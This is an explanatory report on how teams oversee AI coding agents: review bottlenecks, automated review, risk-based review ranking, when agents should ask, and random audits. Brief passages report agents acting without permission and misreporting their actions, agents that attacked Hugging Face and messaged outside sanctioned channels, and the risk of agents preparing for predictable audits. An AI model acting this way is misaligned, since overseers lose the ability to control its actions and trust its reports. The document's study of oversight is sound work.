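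Mollick's main example is a proof that OpenAI announced in September. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Thousands of agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and exchanged about 2.7 million messages. OpenAI divided them into groups, redirected them once and used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. Within each group, the agents shared ideas without human direction. Mollick noted that the proof hadn't yet been formally accepted. On a smaller scale, he described three teams to Codex in a few sentences, and it started 13 agents to fill them.

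If he is right, much of what teams now build into their harnesses will become unnecessary. This is most likely for fixed sequences of steps, which OpenAI had already loosened in Symphony. Osmani's abandoned software for Sonnet 4.5 is also evidence for this. But Osmani thinks harnesses change more than they shrink, because better models take on harder tasks that go wrong in new ways.

The objection is weaker against rules that express what people want or forbid. OpenAI chose the Navier–Stokes problem, and mathematics has an unusually clear standard for a correct answer. But a company has to decide whether its sales report should use the date of the sale. An agent may find that decision in old messages, as the personal assistants Mollick describes find context in his email, but someone must have made it first. If two departments want different dates, better coordination between agents won't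 settle which to use.

Mollick also describes agents that formed teams and communicated in ways nobody had planned, then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in tests it acted without permission and misreported what it had done. Mollick still thinks people need to point agents in the right direction, and he doesn't know how well self-organising agents handle the long, unglamorous work that fills most of an organisation's time. Agents that organise themselves well can do more damage when they pursue the wrong goal, so limits on what they can access become more important as they improve.

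### Anthropic's figures on "meta-work"

Building and running a harness takes people's time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, call human attention the bottleneck for agent output at the company and say that employees have turned to "meta-work", such as building tools that make agents' activity visible and monitoring the agents' progress. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* also counts writing instructions, coordinating several agents and checking their results as meta-work.

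Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, meaning those in which an employee worked with Claude directly. BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* dates the increase to between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. The percentages don't measure working hours, because sessions differ in length and people also read results or discuss agents outside them. The number of meta-work sessions may have risen faster than their share. It would have more than quadrupled if, for instance, employees held twice as many interactive sessions in spring as in autumn.

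The study also found that interactive sessions spent about 80% of their elapsed time waiting for a person. Zhu and colleagues' figure of 64% isn't directly comparable, because they capped the length of each pause. Even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need about half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Diario TI adds that the researchers don't consider an AI laboratory representative of most companies.

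The rise could reflect either of two trends, which the overall percentage doesn't separate. If employees are mostly building checks and tools, the work may save attention later, and its share could fall once the harness is mature. If they are mostly watching and coordinating agents, the work will probably keep growing with the number of agents.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, doesn't count some of this work as time saved. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same results without AI. METR instructed the model to leave out "agent overhead", such as configuring agents and managing their sessions, because that work wouldn't exist without AI. By this method, an afternoon spent setting up agents saves time only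 if it makes later work faster.

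## Reviewing finished work when reviewers cannot read it all

Checks in the harness can reject a change, but most companies still expect a colleague to read it before it reaches the shared code. This review takes longer as agents produce more. A team that falls behind can add reviewers, let work wait, or merge changes that nobody else has read. Companies have tried all three, and several studies have measured the results.

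### What code review is for

The obvious purpose of review is to find faults. In the date filter example, a colleague might notice that the filter leaves out the last day of the range. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists other purposes, such as passing on knowledge, introducing new members to the code and keeping the team aware of changes. The colleague who reads the filter learns where it is and how it works, so two people can repair it instead of one.

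Review also helps settle who is responsible for a change. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an implicit contract in which authors make their changes easy to review and reviewers give their scarce attention in return. An approval means that a second person has agreed to accept the change.

A team can achieve one purpose of code review without the others. A program can find a fault without anyone learning about the code, and a person can take responsibility for a change they haven't read. If the only rule is that each change needs one approval, a reviewer can satisfy it just by clicking a button.

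### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of an unnamed mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies the results using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because the company put no limit on spending on AI coding tools, the paper treats the company's gains as an upper bound, not as typical of the industry.

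Developers who adopted AI early were already more productive than their colleagues, so simply comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated AI's effect. He et al. compared each developer's monthly output after adoption with their output before it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer's output rose by 30% while those colleagues' output rose by 10%, only the difference of 20 percentage points would be attributed to AI.

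Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The study's main estimate is that AI caused a 46% increase. About 12% came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. They don't seem to have raised their counts by splitting work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

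Across the company, pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level while reviewers rose to only 1.5 times theirs, which doubled the load per reviewer. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

He and colleagues count a review as substantive if the reviewer wrote at least one comment, and otherwise as a silent approval. Substantive reviews fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed at around half. Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

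| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but there were also more reviewers, so each did about the same amount of substantive review. The study found that the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Most of the extra work was approved without comment or went through without a human reviewer. These figures are only a rough guide to how closely people looked, because a reviewer may read carefully and approve without comment, or comment only on a spelling mistake.

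Substantive review also remained slow. Before the increase in volume, nine out of ten merged pull requests with a substantive review were finished within about 63 hours of the first saved change. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times improved in 2026 because more changes skipped substantive review.

### Why stable merge and revert rates can hide faults

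The company's merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the week after merging an AI-written change, but they were also more likely to open a new feature, so they may have been busier. He and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable because people would probably have noticed if a large share of the changes had broken the product.

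Faults that take longer to appear are harder to rule out. The merge rate measures how often people accept changes, and a reviewer who doesn't read a faulty change may accept it as readily as a good one. People revert a change only after they notice a fault and trace it to that change. Even then, if agents can repair code quickly, a team may prefer to fix the fault instead of reverting the change.

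The number of bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times its earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs, or they may have been fixing new ones. Without data from the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues couldn't tell which.

Rapid growth can also make the revert rate look better than it is. Suppose a team undoes 2% of its changes, each three months after merging it. It merged 1,000 changes three months ago, so it undoes 20 this month. If it now opens 3,000 pull requests a month, those 20 reverts are 0.7% of this month's pull requests, however good or bad the new work is. The distortion is smaller when growth is slower or people find faults sooner.

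None of these measures would reveal that people no longer understand the code. For example, an agent could write a company's refund code, an AI tool could review it, and it could work for a year with perfect merge and revert records. The company could then change its refund policy and find that nobody knows why the code treats partial refunds separately.

By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, and about 32% had no human reviewer, so at least 22% were both AI-written and had no human reviewer. The developers who requested those changes may have read them, but the data don't show this. The company could test engineers' understanding more directly by asking them to explain randomly chosen recent changes, or by timing their search for a known fault.

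### More code, but less of an increase in finished software

A merged pull request is only a step towards something a customer can use. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University looked at later steps, comparing more than 700 software companies before and after the companies adopted coding agents. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that their data came from Jellyfish, an engineering analytics platform, and covered 2021 to March 2026.

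After adoption, companies produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests. But the rate at which they completed tickets and epics (large features made up of several tickets) showed no statistically significant change. The tickets hadn't become larger or more complex, so companies weren't fitting more work into each one.

The average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, and reviewers wrote 35% more comments on each one, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14%. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) adds that the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for corrections nearly doubled.

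The backlog grows much larger when reviews take longer and submissions also increase. In a steady queue, the number of open items equals the number arriving each day multiplied by the average number of days each stays open. A company that opened 10 pull requests a day would have had about 70 open before adopting agents. With 23% more arriving and each staying open for 10.48 days, it would have about 129.

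The company that He and colleagues studied avoided some of this waiting by letting changes bypass human review. Most companies in the Harvard study seem to have relied more on people. By March 2026, 80% of the companies in the study used some form of AI review, but AI wrote only about 23% of review comments. Infobae reports that AI took part in 10.8% of pull requests, while UA.News reports that it was responsible for 10.8% of them, which could mean that it wrote them. If Infobae is right, AI review was much rarer than at He and colleagues' company, where coverage was 84%.

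In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a service where people store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. Autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types, raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Yet the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

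Comparing 180% with 30% somewhat exaggerates the gap. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the study didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software themselves. The 30% should therefore be compared with the 140% rise in commits from the other tools, which still leaves a large gap.

To explain it, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a series of stages. Each stage combines the output of the previous one with further effort, such as reviewing a change or preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra output from one stage is a poor replacement for human effort at the next. If human effort stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by:

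[θ × A^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

Here A is the factor by which the previous stage's output grows. For small changes, a 1% rise in that output raises the next stage's output by θ%. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, tripling it gives a rise of about 25%, and even unlimited code would give only 26%. Raising output further would require people to put more effort into the next stage or AI to take over some of it.

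The model doesn't prove that review is the main obstacle, because its later stages also include coordination, design and other human work. The three studies also measured different things:

| Study | Compared with | Increase in work produced | Change in finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues: one company | The same developers earlier, adjusted for colleagues' trend | 46% more pull requests per developer | Not measured |
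| Chen and Stratton: over 700 companies | The same companies before adoption | 30% more lines, 23% more pull requests | No significant change in completed tickets or epics |
| Demirer and colleagues: over 100,000 developers | Similar developers a year earlier | Up to 180% more commits | 30% more releases |

The estimates of extra code are so far apart partly because they cover different groups of people. The Harvard averages cover whole companies, including employees who rarely use agents, while Demirer and colleagues measured people who had adopted the tools. The GitHub effects were also larger for less active developers, who can triple their output by going from two commits a week to six.

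The measures of finished work differ too. Someone with a personal project can publish a release without anyone else's approval, but a company ticket often closes only after a colleague reviews the code. That could be why releases rose and completed tickets didn't. Releases also vary in size, from one small fix to a hundred new features. And a result that isn't statistically significant means the researchers couldn't distinguish any increase from ordinary variation, so there may still have been one.

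Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new applications rose overall across four marketplaces, but total use in the first three months after launch did not. The new applications may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

### How people review agents' work in public projects

In public projects, researchers can see who reviewed a change and what they wrote. Studies of these projects differ on whether agents' changes take more or less time to review, partly because the studies include different kinds of pull requests.

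Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, collected about 456,000 agent-written pull requests up to June 2025. In popular projects, people accepted agents' changes less often than human-written ones, but they reviewed and merged Codex's changes faster. Agarwal and colleagues also found that people merged agents' changes several times faster and discussed them less, even when the number of changed lines was the same.

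At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They also received about 9% more human comments. In public projects, a reviewer may already know the task. Agarwal and colleagues report that for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. The corresponding figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. A developer who knows what they asked for can often merge the result sooner than a colleague who has to work that out.

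Whether agents' changes get more comments than human-written ones also depends on whether a study includes changes that nobody discussed. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. Suppose half of agents' changes get no comments and the other half get four each, while 14% of human-written changes get none and the rest get three each. Agents' changes then average two comments and human-written changes about 2.6, even though agents' changes get more comments when someone does discuss them.

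The overall merge rate also depends on the mix of agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 agent-written pull requests from 489 Python projects. People merged 90% of those from Codex but only 38% of those from Devin, another coding agent. Codex wrote almost two-thirds of the sample, which raised the overall merge rate from about 55% to 77%.

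Review habits have also changed. In the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues followed, the share of merged agent changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to around 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human-written changes. But at the company in He and colleagues' study, human review became less common over a similar period. One possible reason for the difference is that the company had a target for merged pull requests, while maintainers of public projects may have become more cautious after their initial enthusiasm. Neither study tested this.

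In one dataset, Agarwal and colleagues found that independent review was more common for agents' changes than for human-written ones if they counted the developer who started the agent as an independent reviewer, but less common if they didn't. That developer didn't write the code, but may share the agent's misunderstanding of the task.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged changes from agents with the same number from people. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce faults, or less likely, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. But the comparison left out rejected changes, and the agents mostly worked on repetitive, well-defined tasks, so it is weak evidence of how complex changes would turn out if nobody read them.

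### Who bears the cost of review

An agent can make changes easier to submit but no easier to review. Li and colleagues describe a developer who used an agent to submit 164 pull requests in three days, after submitting 176 without an agent over the previous three years. Reviewing those 164 at ten minutes each would take more than 27 hours. In an open-source project, the reviewers may be unpaid volunteers.

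Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries to find out when reviewers consider this effort worthwhile. Most respondents didn't treat AI authorship as a reason to reject a change. They looked for a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, and evidence beyond the automated tests. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code after the merge.

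Suppose someone submits the date filter with only the message "Added date filtering". The reviewer has to find out which date it uses, whether the range includes the last day, and who will repair it if the totals are wrong. Rahman and colleagues call this missing groundwork "reviewability debt". An author who spends five minutes supplying the answers can save every reviewer from looking for them. The survey relied on scenarios and self-reports, so it shows what people think they would accept, which may differ from what they approve on a busy day.

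Low-effort submissions can also hurt newcomers who do careful work. In research on open-source projects cited by Rahman and colleagues, Afroz and colleagues estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than it would have been without AI-generated contributions. Some projects have responded with formal rules. Hora and Robbes found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. About three-quarters of those policies required human involvement, and about half required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

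Inside a company, the burden of review falls on colleagues. The target at He and colleagues' company rewarded merged pull requests but not the time people spent reviewing them. Under such a target, a careful reviewer can look less productive than one who approves quickly and returns to their own work. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for review coverage and depth as well as output.

### Automated review as a substitute

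An automated reviewer is usually a language model that reads a proposed change, sometimes with related code and the team's rules, and comments on possible faults. It can examine every change within minutes, and it doesn't get approval fatigue, so it can apply the same instructions to the last change of the day as to the first.

Like the sensors Böckeler assessed, it is unlikely to detect that a ticket specifies the wrong thing. It is better at finding problems that are visible in the code, such as an error message that would expose a password or a new function without a test. Many human comments concern similar problems. Rahman and colleagues cite Haider and Zimmermann's study of 19,450 comments on agents' changes, in which people often raised issues with documentation, style, testing and security.

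There is much less evidence about what these tools miss. The 84% coverage at He and colleagues' company measures how often automated reviews took place, not how many faults they found. The stable revert rate is only indirect evidence, for the reasons above. He and colleagues say that researchers are only beginning to evaluate automated reviewers.

An automated reviewer can also make the same mistakes as the author. For example, a separate evaluator that works from the same ambiguous ticket can misread it in the same way. The risk is probably greater if the reviewer and the author use the same model, because they may rely on the same outdated method.

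Adding automated reviewers helps less if they share the author's misunderstandings. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 50 serious faults, and each reviewer catches 80% of the faults it examines. If the reviewers' misses are independent, the first reviewer leaves 10 faults on average and the second leaves two. But if 20 of the 50 faults come from a misunderstanding that the author and both reviewers share, neither reviewer catches those 20, though each still catches 80% of the others. The first then leaves 26 faults and the second leaves about 21. A third reviewer with the same misunderstanding would remove only about one more.

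The real share of common errors could be much smaller or larger, since neither He and colleagues nor the studies of public projects measured it. A team could estimate it by planting both ordinary coding mistakes and code that correctly implements a misreading of the ticket in a set of changes. If the automated reviewers catch most of the coding mistakes but few of the misreadings, adding more automated reviewers won't help much.

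Automated reviews also take up people's time when they raise false alarms. If a tool leaves two comments on each of 300 changes and a developer needs 30 seconds to judge each comment, judging them all takes five hours, whether or not the comments are useful.

The benefit of automated review depends partly on what it replaces. A tool that reads the whole change may find more faults than a person who approves it without reading, and the sabotage experiment showed how badly human review can fail. But a team could lose a great deal by replacing a reviewer who knows the customers and asks why a report leaves out refunds.

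Even an automated reviewer that found every fault wouldn't spread knowledge of the code among the people who maintain it. Maintainers can ask an agent to explain the code when they need to, but they still have to judge whether the explanation is right. Someone also has to answer for a code change if, for example, it overcharges customers. If the developer who requested the change didn't read it and a tool approved it, the developer may be listed as responsible while nobody at the company can explain what the code does.

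## Deciding which work a person sees

When agents produce more than a team can read, the share of changes that people review closely tends to fall, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied. If nobody decides which changes to review closely, reviewers read whatever arrives first or looks easiest. A team can instead treat its review time as fixed and use it on the changes where review would prevent the most harm.

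### Ranking work by the loss a review prevents

To rank a piece of work, a team needs four estimates:

- p, the chance that the work contains a serious defect
- L, the loss if the defect gets through
- d, the chance that a reviewer catches the defect
- t, the number of minutes the review takes

A review prevents an expected loss of p × d × L. Dividing by t gives the loss prevented per minute:

score = p × d × L / t

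The reviewer starts with the highest score and works down the list until the time runs out.

Suppose a team has 100 finished changes and 300 minutes to review them. It measures losses in hours of repair work and converts harm to customers into the same unit. It assumes reviewers catch 60% of serious defects, so d is 0.6 throughout.

| Kind of change | Number | p | L (hours) | t (minutes) | Loss avoided per review | Loss avoided per minute |
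|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, such as new wording on a page | 80 | 2% | 1 | 5 | 0.012 | 0.0024 |
| Medium, such as a new filter on a sales report | 15 | 5% | 20 | 15 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| Critical, such as new code for charging customers | 5 | 5% | 400 | 40 | 12 | 0.3 |

Reviewing everything would take 825 minutes. In 300 minutes, the reviewers can check all five critical changes, six medium ones and two routine ones, which avoids an expected loss of about 64 hours. If they used the same time to review a random 36% of each group, they would avoid about 25 hours. If they started with the quickest changes, they would complete the most reviews, but all 60 would be of routine changes and would avoid less than one hour's loss.

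After the ranked review, most of the remaining risk is in the critical changes, where defects the first reviewer missed account for an expected loss of 40 hours. A second reviewer who doesn't share the first one's blind spots would catch 60% of them. That avoids nearly 5 hours of loss per change, or 0.12 hours per minute of review, which is three times the score of a medium change. If the team spent 80 of its last 100 minutes on two such second reviews, the total loss avoided would rise from 64 hours to about 70. But if the second reviewer misses the same defects as the first, the second reviews avoid no loss.

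### When the estimates are wrong

A team will rarely know these numbers well, but only the order matters, and doubling every p doesn't change it. The critical changes score 7.5 times as high as the medium ones, so reviewing them first would still be right even if the team had overestimated their risk sevenfold.

Even a larger overestimate does little damage. If the chance of a defect in a critical change is 0.5% rather than the estimated 5%, the ranking avoids 9.6 hours of loss, compared with 10.3 for a ranking based on the right number and 5.8 for random selection.

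Underestimating a risk is much more harmful, because nobody may look at the change at all. A one-line edit to a function that rounds prices can look routine even though every invoice depends on that function. If the team mistakes one of the five critical changes for a routine one, the loss avoided falls from 64 hours to about 53. If it mistakes all five, the reviewers check every medium change and 15 of the 85 that look routine. They would then avoid about 20 hours of loss even if a five-minute check caught 60% of the critical defects in the changes they looked at, and about 9 hours if it caught none, so picking changes at random would be better in either case.

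The value of d can be wrong too. In the sabotage experiment by Ye and colleagues, only 6% of developers detected the malicious code. At that rate, reviewing the five critical changes would avoid 6 hours of loss instead of 60, and each would score below a medium change. Ordinary mistakes are probably easier to find than deliberate sabotage, but if a team has never measured its catch rate, its reviews of its most important work may catch very little.

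The confidence of whoever produced the work is a poor basis for estimating p. In February 2026, OpenAI published its model's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that answers to such problems are hard to verify without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported that, after hearing from experts, the company considered at least five attempts likely to be correct, but an attempt it had been confident in turned out to be wrong. A team can get better estimates from past defects in the same files or databases.

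### When an agent should ask

A ranking applies to finished work, but an agent can also ask a person to make a decision while the work is under way. These questions use the same limited attention. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) worked out when software should ask. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a person's email and could add meetings to their calendar. LookOut estimated how likely the person was to want this, then did nothing, asked, or went ahead, whichever had the highest expected value.

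For a coding agent that has to choose one option or another, the rule comes down to a comparison. The agent should ask if:

chance that its choice is wrong × cost of a wrong choice > cost of interrupting

Suppose an agent is 80% sure that the "date" in a date filter means the date of the sale. Correcting a wrong guess would take the developer 60 minutes, and answering a question would take 5. Guessing would take 12 minutes of the developer's time on average, so the agent should ask. If it were 95% sure, guessing would take 3 minutes on average, and it should proceed without asking. Asking and guessing take the same time on average when the agent is about 92% sure.

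Sometimes the agent can also leave something alone. While adding the filter to the sales page, it may notice that the refunds page has no date filter either. It could add one, ask first, or do nothing. Horvitz gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1, depending on whether the person wants the action. The values here are invented for the example:

| Agent's action | If the developer wants the second filter | If the developer doesn't |
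|---|---|---|
| Add it | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If p is now the chance that the developer wants the filter, the expected value of asking is 0.8p + 0.5(1 − p), and the values for the other two rows are calculated the same way. Doing nothing is best when p is below 25%, asking is best between 25% and 71%, and adding the filter is best above 71%.

These thresholds depend on how busy the person is. If the developer is supervising several agents, the value of asking might drop by 0.1 in both columns. The agent should then ask only when p is between about 38% and 57%. Asking is less valuable partly because questions wait longer for an answer, and that wait rises steeply as the person approaches full load.

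Horvitz also looked for ways to reduce the problems caused by uncertainty. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing. It learned how long people took to read messages of different lengths, so it could wait to offer help until they were probably ready. A coding agent could likewise save its question for a natural break in the developer's work.

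All of this depends on the agent knowing how likely it is to be wrong. If an agent is 95% sure of a guess but such guesses are right only 70% of the time, guessing wastes 18 minutes on average. The agent expects it to waste only 3, so it sees no reason to ask.

Tests suggest that models ask for clarification too rarely. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for whether agents know when not to act, summarises several of them. In ClarifyMT-Bench, ten language models consistently asked too rarely, and the problem got worse as conversations got longer. In Noisy-ToolBench, agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. In CLAMBER, even models that detected an ambiguity struggled to ask a good question about it. These results come from earlier models, and newer ones may do better. Anthropic found that Claude asks more often on complex tasks, but this doesn't show whether it asks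 about the right things.

If a test only counted questions, an agent could do well by asking about everything. *AgentAbstain* therefore pairs each situation in which the agent should hold back with a similar one in which it should act. Its categories include ambiguous instructions and missing details that the action needs.

Developers can also detect ambiguity without relying on the agent's own confidence. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes ClarifyGPT, which has a model produce several solutions to the same request and checks whether they agree. If two versions of the date filter use the date of the sale and a third uses the date of entry, the agent should ask which date to use. This takes extra computing time, but nobody has to look until the versions disagree. The check fails when every version misreads the request in the same way.

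Training can also help. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) presents a coding assistant that detects vague requests and then asks about them, using a model trained for the purpose. Its questions were more relevant and helpful than those of an ordinary model given suitable instructions, and people in its user studies strongly preferred it. But a study participant with one assistant and no other work may welcome questions that would annoy a developer with eight agents, so preference is a weak guide to how often agents should ask at work. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) addresses this problem with "interruption budgets". Under a limit of, say, three questions a day, an agent has to save them for the choices where a wrong guess has the highest expected harm.

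### Auditing work that nobody flagged

Suppose a team estimates that 2% of the changes it labels routine contain a serious defect, and stops reviewing them. It then no longer collects the evidence that would correct the estimate if it were wrong. Agents' questions don't provide that evidence, because an agent that has misunderstood a task without noticing won't ask about it. The team therefore has to review a random sample of routine changes. A program should choose the sample after the work is finished, because reviewers may favour short or interesting changes, and an agent that could predict an audit might prepare for it.

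A run of clean audits is weaker evidence than it seems. If 5% of changes are defective, the chance that 60 audits in a row find no defects is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. So 60 clean audits are still just compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a defect rate of about 5%. By the rule of three, the defect rate after n clean audits could be as high as about 3/n at that confidence level. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a serious complication in a procedure.

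| Audits without a defect | The defect rate could still be | Time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 hours |

The rule assumes that audits catch every defect. If auditors catch only 60% of defects, the defect rate after 60 clean audits could be as high as about 8% (5% divided by 0.6).

A team shouldn't use the upper limit as p in the ranking formula, because it isn't an estimate of the actual rate. Suppose the team has audited one kind of change 60 times and another 600 times without finding a defect. The limits are 5% and 0.5%, so the first kind would score ten times as high only because the team had audited it less. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can distort later decisions in this way, and recommends combining the new results with what people already know. If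 the team's 2% estimate carries as much weight as 50 earlier audits with one defect, 60 clean audits bring the estimate down to 1 in 110, or 0.9%.

Auditors should also record whether the label was right. Suppose one of every 81 changes marked as routine is really critical, and only 5% of those critical changes contain a defect. The team might wait years to find one of those defects by auditing. But an auditor can see that a label is wrong whether or not the code works, and 60 audits have slightly more than an even chance of finding a mislabeled change. The team can then change the rule that produced the label.

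In the example with 100 changes, six random audits take 30 minutes, the time needed to review two medium changes. Moving that time to audits lowers the expected loss avoided from about 64 hours to 62.5. If the team does this every day, it completes its 60 audits in two working weeks.

Reviewing tasks alone doesn't show how agents behave. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which agents exchanged over 70,000 messages outside any sanctioned channel. A team that also wants to know about such behavior has to include some complete session records in its random sample.

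### Evidence that is quicker to check than the work

A team can review more work in the same time if each piece comes with evidence that a person can check quickly. In the ranking formula, good evidence lowers t. It may also lower d, because the reviewer sees less than they would by reading the code, but the evidence can still be worth using.

Suppose a reviewer can judge a medium change in 3 minutes from a short video and a comparison of totals, with a 40% chance of catching a defect. A full review takes 15 minutes and has a 60% chance. After the five critical changes, the reviewers have 100 minutes left. They could fully review six medium changes and avoid 3.6 hours of loss, or check the video and totals for all 15 medium changes in 45 minutes and avoid 6 hours.

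| Evidence | What a person can check quickly | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new | Whether the change fixed the case in the test | Whether the test expects the right answer |
| A video of the feature in use | Whether the feature does what the person had in mind | Cases outside the video, and changes elsewhere in the code |
| Report totals before and after the change | Whether a figure changed that should have stayed the same | Whether the old figure was right |
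| A formal proof that a computer has checked | Whether the formal statement means what the author intended | Whether the written explanation is correct, and whether the result matters |

The reviewer also needs to know where the evidence came from. A test log from the team's shared server is better than one pasted into an agent's summary, because the agent could have run an older version of the code or left out a failure. The person who requested the work can often supply the most useful evidence, such as the March total worked out by hand to check the date filter.

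### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

Mathematicians have the strongest evidence of this kind. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI model can write a theorem and its proof so that a computer can check every step. A specialist might need weeks to follow a long proof, but once Lean has accepted it, someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true needs to read only its statement and the definitions behind it. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems divides the work similarly. Its organisers carefully review new problems before adding them, and software verifies the solutions.

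A person still has to read the statement. Suppose someone wants to prove something about all whole numbers above 5, but mistakenly adds a condition that the numbers be below 4. No such number exists, so Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion about them. Some errors are harder to notice. If an author declares 3 and 5 as natural numbers, Lean calculates 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula can have a different meaning in Lean than on paper.

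OpenAI gave mathematicians a lot to review on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts, most of them by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors.

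Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated both an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts. It said it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Because the other two withdrawn manuscripts depended on the first, a reviewer who started with that one could have prevented all three withdrawals with one review. The ranking formula accounts for such dependence by giving a larger L to results that others rely on.

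The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that isn't an error rate, because many of the others hadn't been checked thoroughly. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Specialists could better estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of the manuscripts without Lean proofs, although each manuscript would take far longer to check than the five minutes in the software example.

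Readers also had trouble finding the results worth checking. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) quotes all three. Townsend's suggestion would have given readers a safer starting point, but the verified results aren't necessarily the important ones. Someone with limited time might prefer to check an important result without a Lean proof, because an expert could still find an error in its mathematics.

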